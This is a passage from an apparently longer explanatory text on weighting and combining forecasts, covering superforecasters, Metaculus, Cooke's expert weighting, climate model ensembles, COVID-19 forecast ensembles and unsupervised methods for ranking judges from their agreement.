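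Experience and effort are harder to separate from ability. Every superforecaster had completed at least one season, while 62 percent of the other participants were new in the fourth season. The superforecasters may also have updated their forecasts more often. When Atanasov and colleagues tuned the algorithm on earlier seasons, it worked best using the most recent 20 percent of forecasts from ordinary teams and the most recent 53 to 73 percent from elite teams. Ordinary participants may have left more old forecasts in place, but there could be other reasons for the difference.

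The tournament did not assign elite status at random, so it cannot precisely measure the effect of selection alone. A cleaner experiment would identify 200 top forecasters, give half of them elite teams and workshops, and leave the other half in ordinary conditions.

The aggregation formula played a smaller part. The project's algorithm favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records and then "extremized" the average, pushing it away from 50 percent. For an average probability p, it calculated

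pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

with a set at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones. An ordinary team forecast of 70 percent therefore became about 78 percent. This can help because forecasters with different pieces of evidence may each be too cautious, but it hurts if they all share the same evidence or the same mistake.

A simple average of the elite forecasters had a Brier score 15 percent lower, and so better, than that of the large crowd with the full algorithm. Sceptics of superforecasting argue that the large crowd still came close to matching the elite. But the algorithm included a milder form of selection, because it gave the most accurate person in the ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of someone with median accuracy.

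Whether 15 or 23 percent counts as close depends on the use. On questions with two outcomes, always giving the correct answer a 68 percent probability would score about 0.203, and always giving it 72 percent would score about 0.156. This difference could matter to an intelligence agency making hundreds of forecasts, but it would be hard to notice on any single forecast.

Better weights or more extremizing would probably not have made the crowd as accurate as the elite groups. Both were about equally well calibrated, meaning that events they called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. The elite groups were better at discrimination, or giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not. Extremizing can correct excessive caution, but two events with the same average forecast still get the same forecast afterward, even if one is more likely.

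The sceptics' stronger objection is that the project had removed the superforecasters from the large crowd. The results therefore show only that the superforecasters beat the other forecasters. A weighted average of all participants, including the superforecasters, might have done better than the superforecasters alone.

### The best against the rest, and against everyone

In *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an employee of Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, compared the site's top users with all the other users and with the whole community. For each yes-or-no question, the analysis ranked users by their reputation before the question opened and selected the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. Each group's forecast was a median that gave recent forecasts more weight.

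The top five forecasters did worse on average than everyone else combined. Larger elite groups did better, and groups of the top 20 or more beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. On questions with more than 200, the rest always did better on average. No elite group clearly beat the whole community, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters, the elite groups did worse than the community on average.

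On Metaculus, the best forecasters could beat the rest but still be less accurate than the whole crowd combined. Removing the 5 to 30 users with the lowest reputations also made the community's forecast slightly worse. Both results differ from those of Mannes and colleagues.

Reputation on Metaculus mixes accuracy with participation. New users start below average, so removing low scorers may mostly have removed newcomers instead of bad forecasters. The community forecast is also a median, which already limits the influence of extreme answers. If nine people say 20 percent and one says 90, the mean is 27 percent but the median is 20, so removing the outlier changes only the mean.

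Old forecasts may matter even more. Metaculus scores a forecast over the whole time a question is open, which can be months or years. If ten excellent forecasters answer on the first day and never return, a crowd of 200 that includes several people who have read the latest news may become more accurate than them. The employee thought this could explain a sizeable part of the result. A company that pays ten people to update their forecasts every week would not have this problem.

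The analysis also included few questions with many forecasters. It had 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, but only 175 with at least 200 and 27 with at least 600.

Metaculus's algorithm beat both the elite groups and the community in most comparisons. It gives better forecasters more weight without ignoring the others, and it extremizes the result. The analysis did not separate the effects of weighting and extremizing, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using track records. But the analysis shows that people with weaker records can still be worth including, at a lower weight.

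### Weighting experts by test questions

Many experts have no track record. A volcanologist advising on the chance of an eruption, or an engineer estimating how often a reactor valve fails, may never have made a scored forecast. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method for giving such experts a short record. The analyst asks them questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

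For each test question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert should think the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the lowest number, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 percent chance of being below the highest. If the expert is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the true values will fall between the lowest and highest numbers, half of them on each side of the middle one.

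Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert's results would differ from the stated probabilities by at least as much as the real expert's did. Suppose five of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90 percent ranges. A well-calibrated expert would average one miss in ten and would have five or more only about once in 600 attempts, so this expert's calibration score would be very low.

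An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores. Experts with calibration scores below a cutoff get a weight of zero. In the usual version, the analyst chooses the cutoff that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions. Because calibration scores vary so much, one or two experts often get nearly all the weight.

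That makes overfitting a danger. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke cross-validated Cooke's method on 33 professional studies. When they used 80 percent of the questions to set the weights, the method beat equal weights on the remaining questions in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with 32 on the questions used to set the weights.

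The 26 wins depend on how Cooke's scoring weighs calibration against precision. On new questions, the weighted combinations were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. That trade may suit someone who needs a narrow range, but a person planning for a rare disaster may prefer the wider, better-calibrated one.

Robert Clemen has been a prominent critic of Cooke's method. Budescu and Chen report that in comparisons by Clemen and by Lin and Cheng, Cooke's weights generally did better than equal weights or the best expert. They add that the weights can change with the scoring rule and the test questions. They also cite Soll and Larrick's objection that the method tends to rely too heavily on a few people, which can lead to extreme forecasts when the test questions do not closely resemble the real ones.

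Cross-validation cannot resolve this last objection, because it only tests the weights on other test questions, whose answers already exist. The real questions may concern an eruption or accident that has never happened, and a good memory for past measurements may not help much with those.

### Superforecasters on AI progress

The same problem arises when forecasters with excellent records turn to an unfamiliar subject. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, held a tournament on risks to human survival with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Most of its questions about extinction will not resolve for decades, but it also included questions about nearer events. In 2025, the institute scored the forecasts of those events in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

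Across all the short-term questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while experts in the field gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On four questions about AI benchmarks, including this one, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

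On the 0-to-1 scale, a forecast of 2.3 percent for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, and one of 8.6 percent scores 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Adding more superforecasters with the same view could not have helped, and extremizing would have made the forecast worse.

The superforecasters had earned their status mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months. Assuming that things will continue much as before often works well on such questions, but it may have misled them about a technology that was improving unusually fast. The tournament results are not enough to establish whether this caused their errors. Participants also discussed the questions in teams and tried to persuade one another, which could have made their errors more similar.

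Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have helped only a little. If an outcome occurs, the superforecasters' forecast of 9.7 percent has a Brier score of 0.82, the experts' 24.6 percent scores 0.57, and the average, 17.2 percent, scores 0.69. The average is better than the superforecasters' forecast but worse than the experts', because both groups' forecasts were too low.

Four benchmark questions are also too few to show that experts are generally better at forecasting AI. If progress is faster than people expect, it will probably exceed their forecasts on several benchmarks at once, so the four results are closer to one test than to four independent ones. The superforecasters' earlier record was much longer, but its hundreds of questions were about elections, treaties and wars, and hardly tested how they would judge a rapidly changing technology.

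## How do climate and epidemic scientists decide which models to trust?

Track records help climate scientists even less than they helped with the superforecasters' predictions about AI, because nobody can yet score a projection for the year 2100. But epidemic forecasters can score most of their predictions within a month. Both fields combine results from many models, and scientists in both have argued over whether every model should count equally.

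### One vote per climate model

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. For the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research groups around the world run their models on the same scenarios of future emissions. Scientists usually summarised the results by weighting all models equally, taking the simple average as the best estimate and the spread as a rough measure of uncertainty. They call this "model democracy".

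*The end of model democracy?* (Knutti, 2010) compares the problem to planning a garden party. The host has a newspaper's weather forecast, a neighbouring farmer's prediction and the look of the sky, and must decide whether to give all three equal weight.

The number of climate models from each institution is partly an accident. The third phase of CMIP included 23 models from 16 institutions, so averaging them equally would give some institutions more weight than others. Research groups also share code. Pirtle (2010) notes that scientists commonly treated the models as independent and became more confident when several agreed, although the field had no systematic way to check their independence.

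Averaging can also hide large changes when models disagree about where they will happen. Suppose one model predicts 20 percent more rain in the north of a country and 20 percent less in the south, and another predicts the reverse. Their average shows no change in either region. Knutti and his co-authors warned that averaging can hide predicted changes in rainfall this way.

### The hot models

The debate became more urgent with CMIP6, the project's sixth phase, which supplied models for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Climate sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. It is 5 °C or more in about 20 percent of these models, according to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*. The IPCC's best estimate was 3 °C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

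*Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) lists the IPCC's evidence that did not depend on counting models: ancient climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of individual physical processes. According to Hausfather and colleagues, the CMIP6 models, which include the hot ones, treat ice, water and clouds in more sophisticated ways than earlier models did, but individual improvements can change how strongly a model responds to warming.

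The IPCC stopped treating all the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. Its "assessed global warming" combined model results with constraints from observations. This gave a more realistic picture of global temperature, but Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* points out that people who study local impacts need data on daily extremes or rainfall, which they still have to take from individual models.

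Researchers who averaged all the available models could therefore exaggerate the impacts of climate change. Lange cites a project that supplies climate data for impact studies, in which two of the five models project too much warming. Climate Foresight describes a projection of mass extinction in the oceans that assumed about 5 °C of warming by 2100 and 18 °C by 2300, an outcome it calls extremely unlikely.

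Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, urged other researchers to follow the IPCC's example. One suggestion is to organise results by the amount of warming instead of by date. A model that warms too quickly may reach 2 °C of warming a decade early but still give a useful picture of rainfall at that level of warming. For studies that need dates, they suggest using only models whose response to carbon dioxide falls within the IPCC's likely range, which was set using evidence from outside the ensemble.

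Other climate scientists objected in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2022). How much weight to give hot models depends on what the projection is for. Someone who wants the most likely temperature in 2080 should give them little weight. An engineer designing a sea wall also needs to know what would happen if the climate turned out to be unusually sensitive, and a hot model can help with that even if it is probably wrong.

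### Weighting by fit and by duplication

Leaving out hot models deals with implausible members but not with near-copies. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed a formula that deals with both. Before rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1, model i gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

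where the sum covers every other model j.

Dᵢ is the distance between the model's simulation of the past and the observations. The numerator is 1 for a perfect fit and shrinks toward 0 as the fit gets worse. The constant σ_D controls how quickly it shrinks.

Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. An exact copy has a distance of 0 and adds 1 to the denominator, while a very different model adds almost nothing. So two identical models each get half the weight that one would get alone, and ten identical models each get a tenth. The constant σ_S sets how similar two models must be to count as near-copies.

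Suppose models A and B share most of their code and C comes from an unrelated group. A and B differ by 0.2 times σ_S, so each adds exp(−0.04), or about 0.96, to the other's denominator. C differs from both by 2 times σ_S, so it adds only exp(−4), or about 0.02, to each of their denominators.

| Model | Projected warming | D/σ_D | Numerator | Denominator | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 °C | 1.0 | 0.368 | 1.979 | 18% |
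| B | 4.8 °C | 1.1 | 0.298 | 1.979 | 15% |
| C | 3.0 °C | 0.6 | 0.698 | 1.037 | 67% |

The simple average of the three projections is 4.1 °C, and the weighted average is 3.6 °C. Both parts of the formula contribute to the difference. Weighting only by fit would give 3.8 °C, and discounting only the duplication would give 3.9 °C.

The result also depends on σ_D, which someone has to choose. Halving it would raise C's weight to about 95 percent, which is close to trusting one model, while doubling it would lower the weight to about 53 percent.

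A weakness of the denominator is that if two groups independently build excellent models, the formula will treat the models partly as copies because their outputs are similar. But similar outputs do seem to reflect shared origins. Brunner (2021) shows a family tree of the CMIP6 models, built only from their simulated temperature and air pressure, in which models that experts know to be related are close together.

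Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to CMIP6 in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*. Under a very high emissions scenario, weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7 °C, because some of the models that projected the most warming fitted past observations poorly.

### Does fitting the past predict the future?

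A model can match past observations for the wrong reasons. If its clouds reflect too much sunlight and its oceans absorb too little heat, the two errors may cancel in the twentieth century but not in the twenty-first. Knutti and his co-authors also worried that scientists use the same data to develop, evaluate and weight models. This is like choosing students by their marks on an exam whose answers they have seen. They added that scientists had little agreement on how to tell good models from bad ones.

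Climate scientists try to answer this objection with a "perfect model" test. They pick one model and treat its simulated past and future as the real ones. They weight the other models by how well they match that past, then use the weighted average to predict that future. Since they already have the simulated future, they can check the prediction immediately. They repeat the test with each of the other models as the truth.

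*Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports such a test for CMIP6, in which weights based on the warming trend from 1970 to 2014 and on the models' independence performed well. The trend is a sensible basis for weighting because it correlates closely with future warming across the models. A model's average past climate can be a poorer guide, since developers can adjust a model to reproduce today's temperatures without making its response to carbon dioxide more accurate.

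Knutti and colleagues also checked their formula with a perfect model test. They then applied the formula to Arctic sea ice and temperature, and concluded that for some questions it is "meaningless to treat all models equally".

These tests show that a weighting method can work in worlds like those the models simulate. They can be too easy when the model treated as the truth has a close relative among the remaining models, because the method can succeed by finding that relative, and the real climate has none. The tests also can't detect an error that all the models share, such as leaving out the carbon released by thawing soil.

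### A weekly contest of epidemic models

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts from universities, companies and government teams in April 2020. Each week, it combined them into an ensemble that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in its public forecasts. The Hub's researchers repeatedly tested whether to trust the models with the best recent records. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

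Teams gave each forecast as a set of quantiles. If a team's 90 percent quantile for weekly cases was 1,000, the team thought there was a 90 percent chance of 1,000 cases or fewer. The Hub scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which averages a penalty over all the quantiles, so lower scores are better. For a quantile q at probability level τ, the penalty is 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if the actual count y is no higher than q, and 2τ(y − q) if it is higher. For the quantile of 1,000, the penalty would be 20 if there were 900 cases and 180 if there were 1,100, because the team had called the higher count unlikely.

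The Hub's standard method took the median of all the models' forecasts at each quantile, with equal weights. It had used the mean until July 2020, but an occasional absurd forecast could distort it. *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from February 2021, when Ohio reported a large batch of older deaths all at once. About a third of the models extrapolated from this spike as if it were a real surge and predicted far more deaths than the state had ever reported. The median stayed reasonable, but a weighted mean was unreasonably high if it gave these models even a little weight. For example, if a forecast of 500,000 deaths has 2 percent of the weight and the others average 500, the weighted mean is almost 10,500.

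The main alternatives were "trained" ensembles, which kept the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and weighted them by those scores. A model whose score was R times that of a simple baseline got a weight proportional to

exp(−θR)

If θ is 0, all ten models count equally. If θ is 5, three models with R values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 get weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Each week, the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks, then combined the ten models with a weighted mean or a weighted median.

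During development, from July 2020 to April 2021, the trained ensembles did better than their untrained counterparts for both cases and deaths. The researchers then stopped adjusting the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained ensemble for deaths beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week, but the trained ensembles for cases did worse than the equally weighted median. For weekly cases in a state, the weighted mean's average score was about 2,005 higher than the equally weighted median's, and the weighted median's was about 2,387 higher (higher scores are worse).

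### Why the best case models changed so quickly

Reported cases usually rise or fall before deaths do, which gave forecasters of deaths an early signal. The best death models could therefore anticipate turning points, and a few kept performing well for a long time. Forecasters of cases had no comparable signal. Many of the case models with the best records assumed that the recent trend would continue, an assumption that fails when the trend changes.

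In July 2021, a single model, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best scores. The trained ensemble gave it more weight just as the wave began to fade. The model kept predicting growth and, a few weeks later, had the worst score. Much the same happened with another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

When Ray and colleagues reran the earlier forecasts, limiting each model's weight to 20 or 30 percent greatly improved the trained ensemble's case forecasts. A 10 percent limit, which gave all ten models equal weight, helped less. They chose these limits in hindsight, but the Hub adopted the 30 percent limit for its trained forecasts in January 2022. It had made a trained ensemble its official method for deaths in November 2021.

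Removing outliers would not have solved the problem with case forecasts. At the start of new waves, at most two models typically predicted the growth accurately, and they looked much like others that had predicted surges that never came. Taking the median mostly discarded these correct forecasts too. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that during the growth phases of three major waves, the forecasts' 95 percent ranges contained the actual number of cases less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

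The success with deaths was not repeated in Europe, where trained ensembles did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so often only a few of the ten best models overall forecast a given country. A model's past accuracy in one country may also not have predicted its accuracy in another.

### How many models does an outbreak ensemble need?

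*Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested every possible combination of the regularly submitted models in five sets of US influenza and COVID-19 forecasts. Every ensemble of four or more models beat the simple baseline. Increasing the ensemble size from four models to seven improved forecasts of influenza hospital admissions by only 2 percent on average, but it cut the spread in performance between ensembles (the interquartile range) by 56.5 percent. For an organiser who can't tell which models are good, the main benefit of adding a few more is a lower risk of choosing a bad group.

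Fox and colleagues also compared two ways of selecting models. Choosing the models with the best individual records beat a random group of the same size 63 percent of the time, and choosing the group whose combined forecasts had done best in the past did so 88 percent of the time. The second method accounts for how the models' errors offset each other, as greedy selection does in machine learning. With four models, it did about as well as the Hub's published ensemble of all the submitted models, so it saved effort without clearly improving accuracy.

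European data give less support for selection. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) studied a year of COVID-19 forecasts for five countries. Each week, they selected the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. None of these selected groups consistently beat the equally weighted median of all the models. Some small groups beat it, but Becker and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them in advance. They suggest this may be another case of the forecast combination puzzle.

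They also found that mixing different types of model, such as statistical models and simulations of how a disease spreads, gave no clear advantage. They advise collecting about four to six models and taking the unweighted median. However, they selected models by individual scores and did not test the group-based method that worked better for Fox and colleagues. Their data also contained no near-identical models and none that were clearly poor throughout, the cases where selection can help most.

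Some outbreak ensembles are smaller than this. Australia invited only a few institutes to contribute, and its ensemble contained an average of 3.03 models, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*. All four teams contributed at the same time only during the first Omicron wave, when the ensemble performed worst, so its record can't show whether the fourth model helped.

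Forecasts from recent influenza seasons show that training methods, like sets of models, are hard to choose. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared six trained ensembles with the CDC's equally weighted median over three winters. The table shows three of the six. A ratio below 1 means the trained ensemble scored better than the equally weighted median.

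| Forecasts | Winter | Weighted median, 2 weeks' training | Weighted median, 6 weeks' training | Weighted mean, 2 weeks' training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 2022–23 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 2.32 |
| National | 2023–24 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| National | 2024–25 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| States | 2022–23 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| States | 2023–24 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| States | 2024–25 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

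At least one trained ensemble beat the equally weighted median in every row, but nobody could have known which one beforehand. The weighted mean with two weeks' training had the best national score in 2024–25, but two winters earlier its score was more than twice as bad as the equally weighted median's. State results were steadier, and both ensembles with two weeks' training beat the equally weighted median in all three winters. Frutos and colleagues still prefer the equally weighted median until a trained method proves more consistent.

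### Quick scores and stable skill

Epidemic forecasters can test whether selecting models works, because they know the outcome of even a four-week forecast a month later. Climate scientists can't do this with projections for the end of the century. As Knutti observed in a talk on model democracy, repeated checks can establish confidence in weather forecasts but not in projections of climate change, which scientists can only test indirectly.

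Even a month can be too long to wait for outcomes, however. With a four-week training window, only one week of four-week-ahead forecasts has known outcomes when forecasters set the ensemble's weights. A longer window provides more scores, but many come from an earlier phase of the epidemic, when different models may have been better.

Long-range climate projections have no scores, but a model that responds too strongly to carbon dioxide will probably do so in every decade it simulates. Evidence from an ice age or from the warming since 1970 can therefore reveal a lasting trait of the model, whereas a good score for predicting COVID-19 cases in July 2021 was out of date by August.

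## Can trusted members be found by their agreement alone?

Without gold labels, the only evidence of the members' accuracy is their own answers. Those answers can still show a lot about who is accurate, as long as the members don't make the same mistakes.

### Why accurate members agree more often

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, worked out the link between agreement and accuracy for yes-or-no questions. Suppose member i is right with probability pᵢ and another member is right with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, their expected agreement is

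pᵢp + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p)

For two members i and j, the difference in expected agreement with that other member is

(pⱼ − pᵢ)(2p − 1)

If p is above one half, the second factor is positive, so the more accurate member agrees more often. When the other member is right 70 percent of the time, a member with 80 percent accuracy agrees with it on 62 percent of questions, and a member with 60 percent accuracy agrees with it on 54 percent.

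Nobody needs to know which members are better than chance. If each member's score is their average agreement with everyone else in a group of N, the difference becomes

(pⱼ − pᵢ)(2p − 1)(N − 2)/(N − 1)

where p is now the mean accuracy of everyone except i and j. The last factor appears because i and j agree with each other equally often, which adds the same amount to both scores.

If the other members are right exactly half the time, a member's agreement with them carries no information about its accuracy. If they are right less than half the time, more accurate members agree with them less often. For example, when the others are right 40 percent of the time, a member with 80 percent accuracy agrees with them on 44 percent of questions, while a member with 60 percent accuracy agrees on 48 percent, so choosing by agreement selects the less accurate member.

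Kurvers and colleagues tested the prediction on four sets of real decisions. The forecasters came from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, and the city task asked which of two US cities had more people. The last column shows the rank correlation between people's agreement with the others and their accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation |
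|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| City sizes | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The figure for radiologists may be lower partly because of how the study measured accuracy. Only 27 of the 155 women had cancer, so agreement depended mostly on the healthy women, while the accuracy score gave the two groups equal weight.

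The researchers also checked whether agreement could identify good judges in advance. They measured agreement on up to 60 cases, then used other cases to score the people who had agreed most. In all four data sets, these people were more accurate than average, and the advantage grew with more cases or a stricter cutoff. About 20 to 30 cases were enough to identify good judges reliably. People in these data sets differed widely in skill, and it would take far more cases to separate a judge who is right 72 percent of the time from one who is right 70 percent of the time.

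Groups of three whose members agreed more often had more accurate majority votes, mainly because their members were individually more accurate. This seems to contradict the advice to choose members who disagree. Kurvers and colleagues found that good judges resembled one another, while poor judges were wrong in many different ways, so disagreement was often a sign of poor judgment. However, they note that people selected for their agreement may do better or worse than a majority vote of everyone.

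### Cases where the majority is wrong

Agreement was linked to accuracy only in "kind" cases, where most people were right. The link did not hold in "wicked" cases because most people were wrong (p in the formula is below one half), so anyone who was right disagreed with most of the others.

A radiologist with a rare ability to solve wicked cases can therefore look unreliable. Suppose 80 percent of cases are kind and 20 percent are wicked, and the other radiologists are right on 80 percent of the kind cases and 30 percent of the wicked ones.

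| | Radiologist X | Radiologist Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right on kind cases | 90% | 85% |
| Right on wicked cases | 20% | 70% |
| Right overall | 76% | 82% |
| Agreement with the others | 72% | 65% |

Y is more accurate than X and would add more to the group, because Y is often right when the others are wrong, but selection by agreement would keep X.

### Estimating error rates from votes

Average agreement gives every other member's vote equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method that gives more weight to members who seem more accurate. They wanted to estimate how often people made errors when recording information about patients whose true condition was unknown.

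The method starts by guessing the correct answers, usually by majority vote. It treats these guesses as correct and counts each member's errors separately for each true answer. For a dermatologist, this gives one error rate for malignant moles and another for benign ones. The method also estimates how common each answer is.

Next, it uses the error rates to reconsider every question. The probability that k is the correct answer is proportional to

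πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × … × θ_Nₖ

where πₖ is how common answer k is, and θⱼₖ is the probability that member j would vote as they did if k were correct. The method then recalculates the error rates from these probabilities, counting a question with an 80 percent chance of "yes" as 0.8 of a "yes" and 0.2 of a "no". It repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and one judge is currently estimated to be right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent of the time. If the first judge answers "yes" and the others answer "no", the odds in favour of "yes" are 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the method chooses the more accurate judge's answer over the majority's.

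Separate error rates also help with members who lean toward one answer. If a dermatologist calls 95 percent of malignant moles malignant, but also half of the benign ones, a verdict of "malignant" raises the odds of cancer by a factor of only 1.9, while a verdict of "benign" lowers them by a factor of 10.

The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", can settle on a solution that is not the best one. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) report in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that it also often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. A judge with an estimated error rate of zero settles the question, however many others disagree. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this by starting with a weak assumption that members are right about 60 percent of the time, given the weight of roughly eight earlier ratings.

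### Working backward from pairs of members

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a more direct way to rank members. Count each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1. The covariance between the answers of members i and j, which measures how far they move together, is then

(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

Here πᵢ is member i's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on questions whose true answer is "yes" and on those whose true answer is "no"), and b is the share of "yes" questions minus the share of "no" questions.

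The accuracies of three members can be calculated from their covariances, without gold labels. Suppose b is 0 and the covariances are 0.48 between A and B, 0.16 between A and C, and 0.12 between B and C. Multiplying A's two covariances and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64. This equals (2π_A − 1)², so 2π_A − 1 is 0.8 and A is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 60 percent for C.

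But the square of −0.8 is also 0.64, and that value would make A right only 10 percent of the time. The user can't tell from the votes alone whether everyone's answers are reversed, so they have to assume that most members are better than chance. If b is unknown, the method still ranks the members but doesn't give their exact accuracies.

Larger groups have many more pairs, and their covariances are noisy. To combine them, Parisi and colleagues adjust the diagonal of the covariance matrix and then calculate its leading eigenvector, the list of numbers, one per member, that best reproduces the pattern of covariances. They use these numbers as voting weights and call the result a spectral meta-learner. In simulations with 100 independent members and 600 questions, the most accurate member ranked first in at least 80 percent of runs and in the top five in more than 99 percent.

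Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one assumes conditional independence, which means that for any given true answer, one member's mistake does not make another's more or less likely.

### When the members who agree are wrong together

In simulations by Kurvers and colleagues, the link between agreement and accuracy usually held even when members were strongly correlated. But those simulations spread the correlation evenly across the group, and the researchers warn that the link may not hold when some subgroups are more correlated than others.

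Suppose a panel has nine judges, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. Five form a clique that always gives identical answers and is right 60 percent of the time. The other four make independent errors and are each right 80 percent of the time. The table shows how often a judge of each kind agrees with the rest of the panel.

| | Judge in the clique | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
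| Agreement with judges in the clique | 100% | 56% |
| Agreement with independent judges | 56% | 68% |
| Mean agreement with the other eight | 78% | about 61% |

Choosing the five judges with the highest agreement keeps the wrong five, a clique that always votes together. They are right 60 percent of the time, and so is the majority of all nine, because the clique's five votes always decide the result. A majority vote of any three of the independent judges would be right about 90 percent of the time. The panel's mean accuracy is 69 percent, so it meets the condition that p is above one half but not the condition that the judges are independent.

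A clique can distort this kind of selection even when it is a minority. If three of the nine judges were identical and the other six were independent, the three would still have the highest agreement, at 67 percent compared with about 64 for the others. A majority vote of all nine would be right 86 percent of the time, but the three judges with the highest agreement would be right only 60 percent of the time.

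Dawid and Skene's method also fails on the panel with five identical judges. It starts from the majority vote, which is always their answer, so it estimates that they never make mistakes, and the independent judges' votes then can't change the result. Few real panels are this extreme, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the method recovered little of the accuracy that nine LLM judges lost through shared errors.

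The spectral method can resist a small clique. In the simplest case, the clique's answers are unrelated to the truth. Each independent member then adds (2π − 1)² to one total, where π is the member's accuracy. Each clique member adds the same expression to a second total, but there π measures how faithfully the member follows the clique. With enough questions, the method ignores the clique entirely if the clique's total is smaller. A perfect follower adds 1 and an independent judge with 80 percent accuracy adds 0.36, so it takes about three such judges to outweigh each perfect follower.

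In simulations with 100 members, 20 of them in a clique, the spectral method, unlike the majority vote, was still almost perfect. Every method failed once the clique was large enough. On the nine-judge panel, the spectral method gives each of the five identical judges about six times the weight of an independent one.

### Methods that allow for shared errors

Later researchers tried to find cliques from the votes alone. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, assume that members belong to groups, each following its own hidden source. If all members are independent, the covariances q between any four of them satisfy q₁₂q₃₄ = q₁₄q₃₂, because both sides are products of the same four accuracies. A pair with a shared source breaks many of these equations, so the method groups the pairs that break them most.

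To choose a small subset, the method takes the member of each group that it estimates to be most accurate, then keeps the best of those. Jaffe and colleagues tested this on about a hundred programs that look for cancer mutations in DNA. The table compares the balanced error, in percent, of an equal vote among five programs with that of a majority vote among all the programs.

| Data set | All programs | Best five, assuming independence | Best five, from different groups | Best five by true accuracy |
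|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| S2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| S3 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

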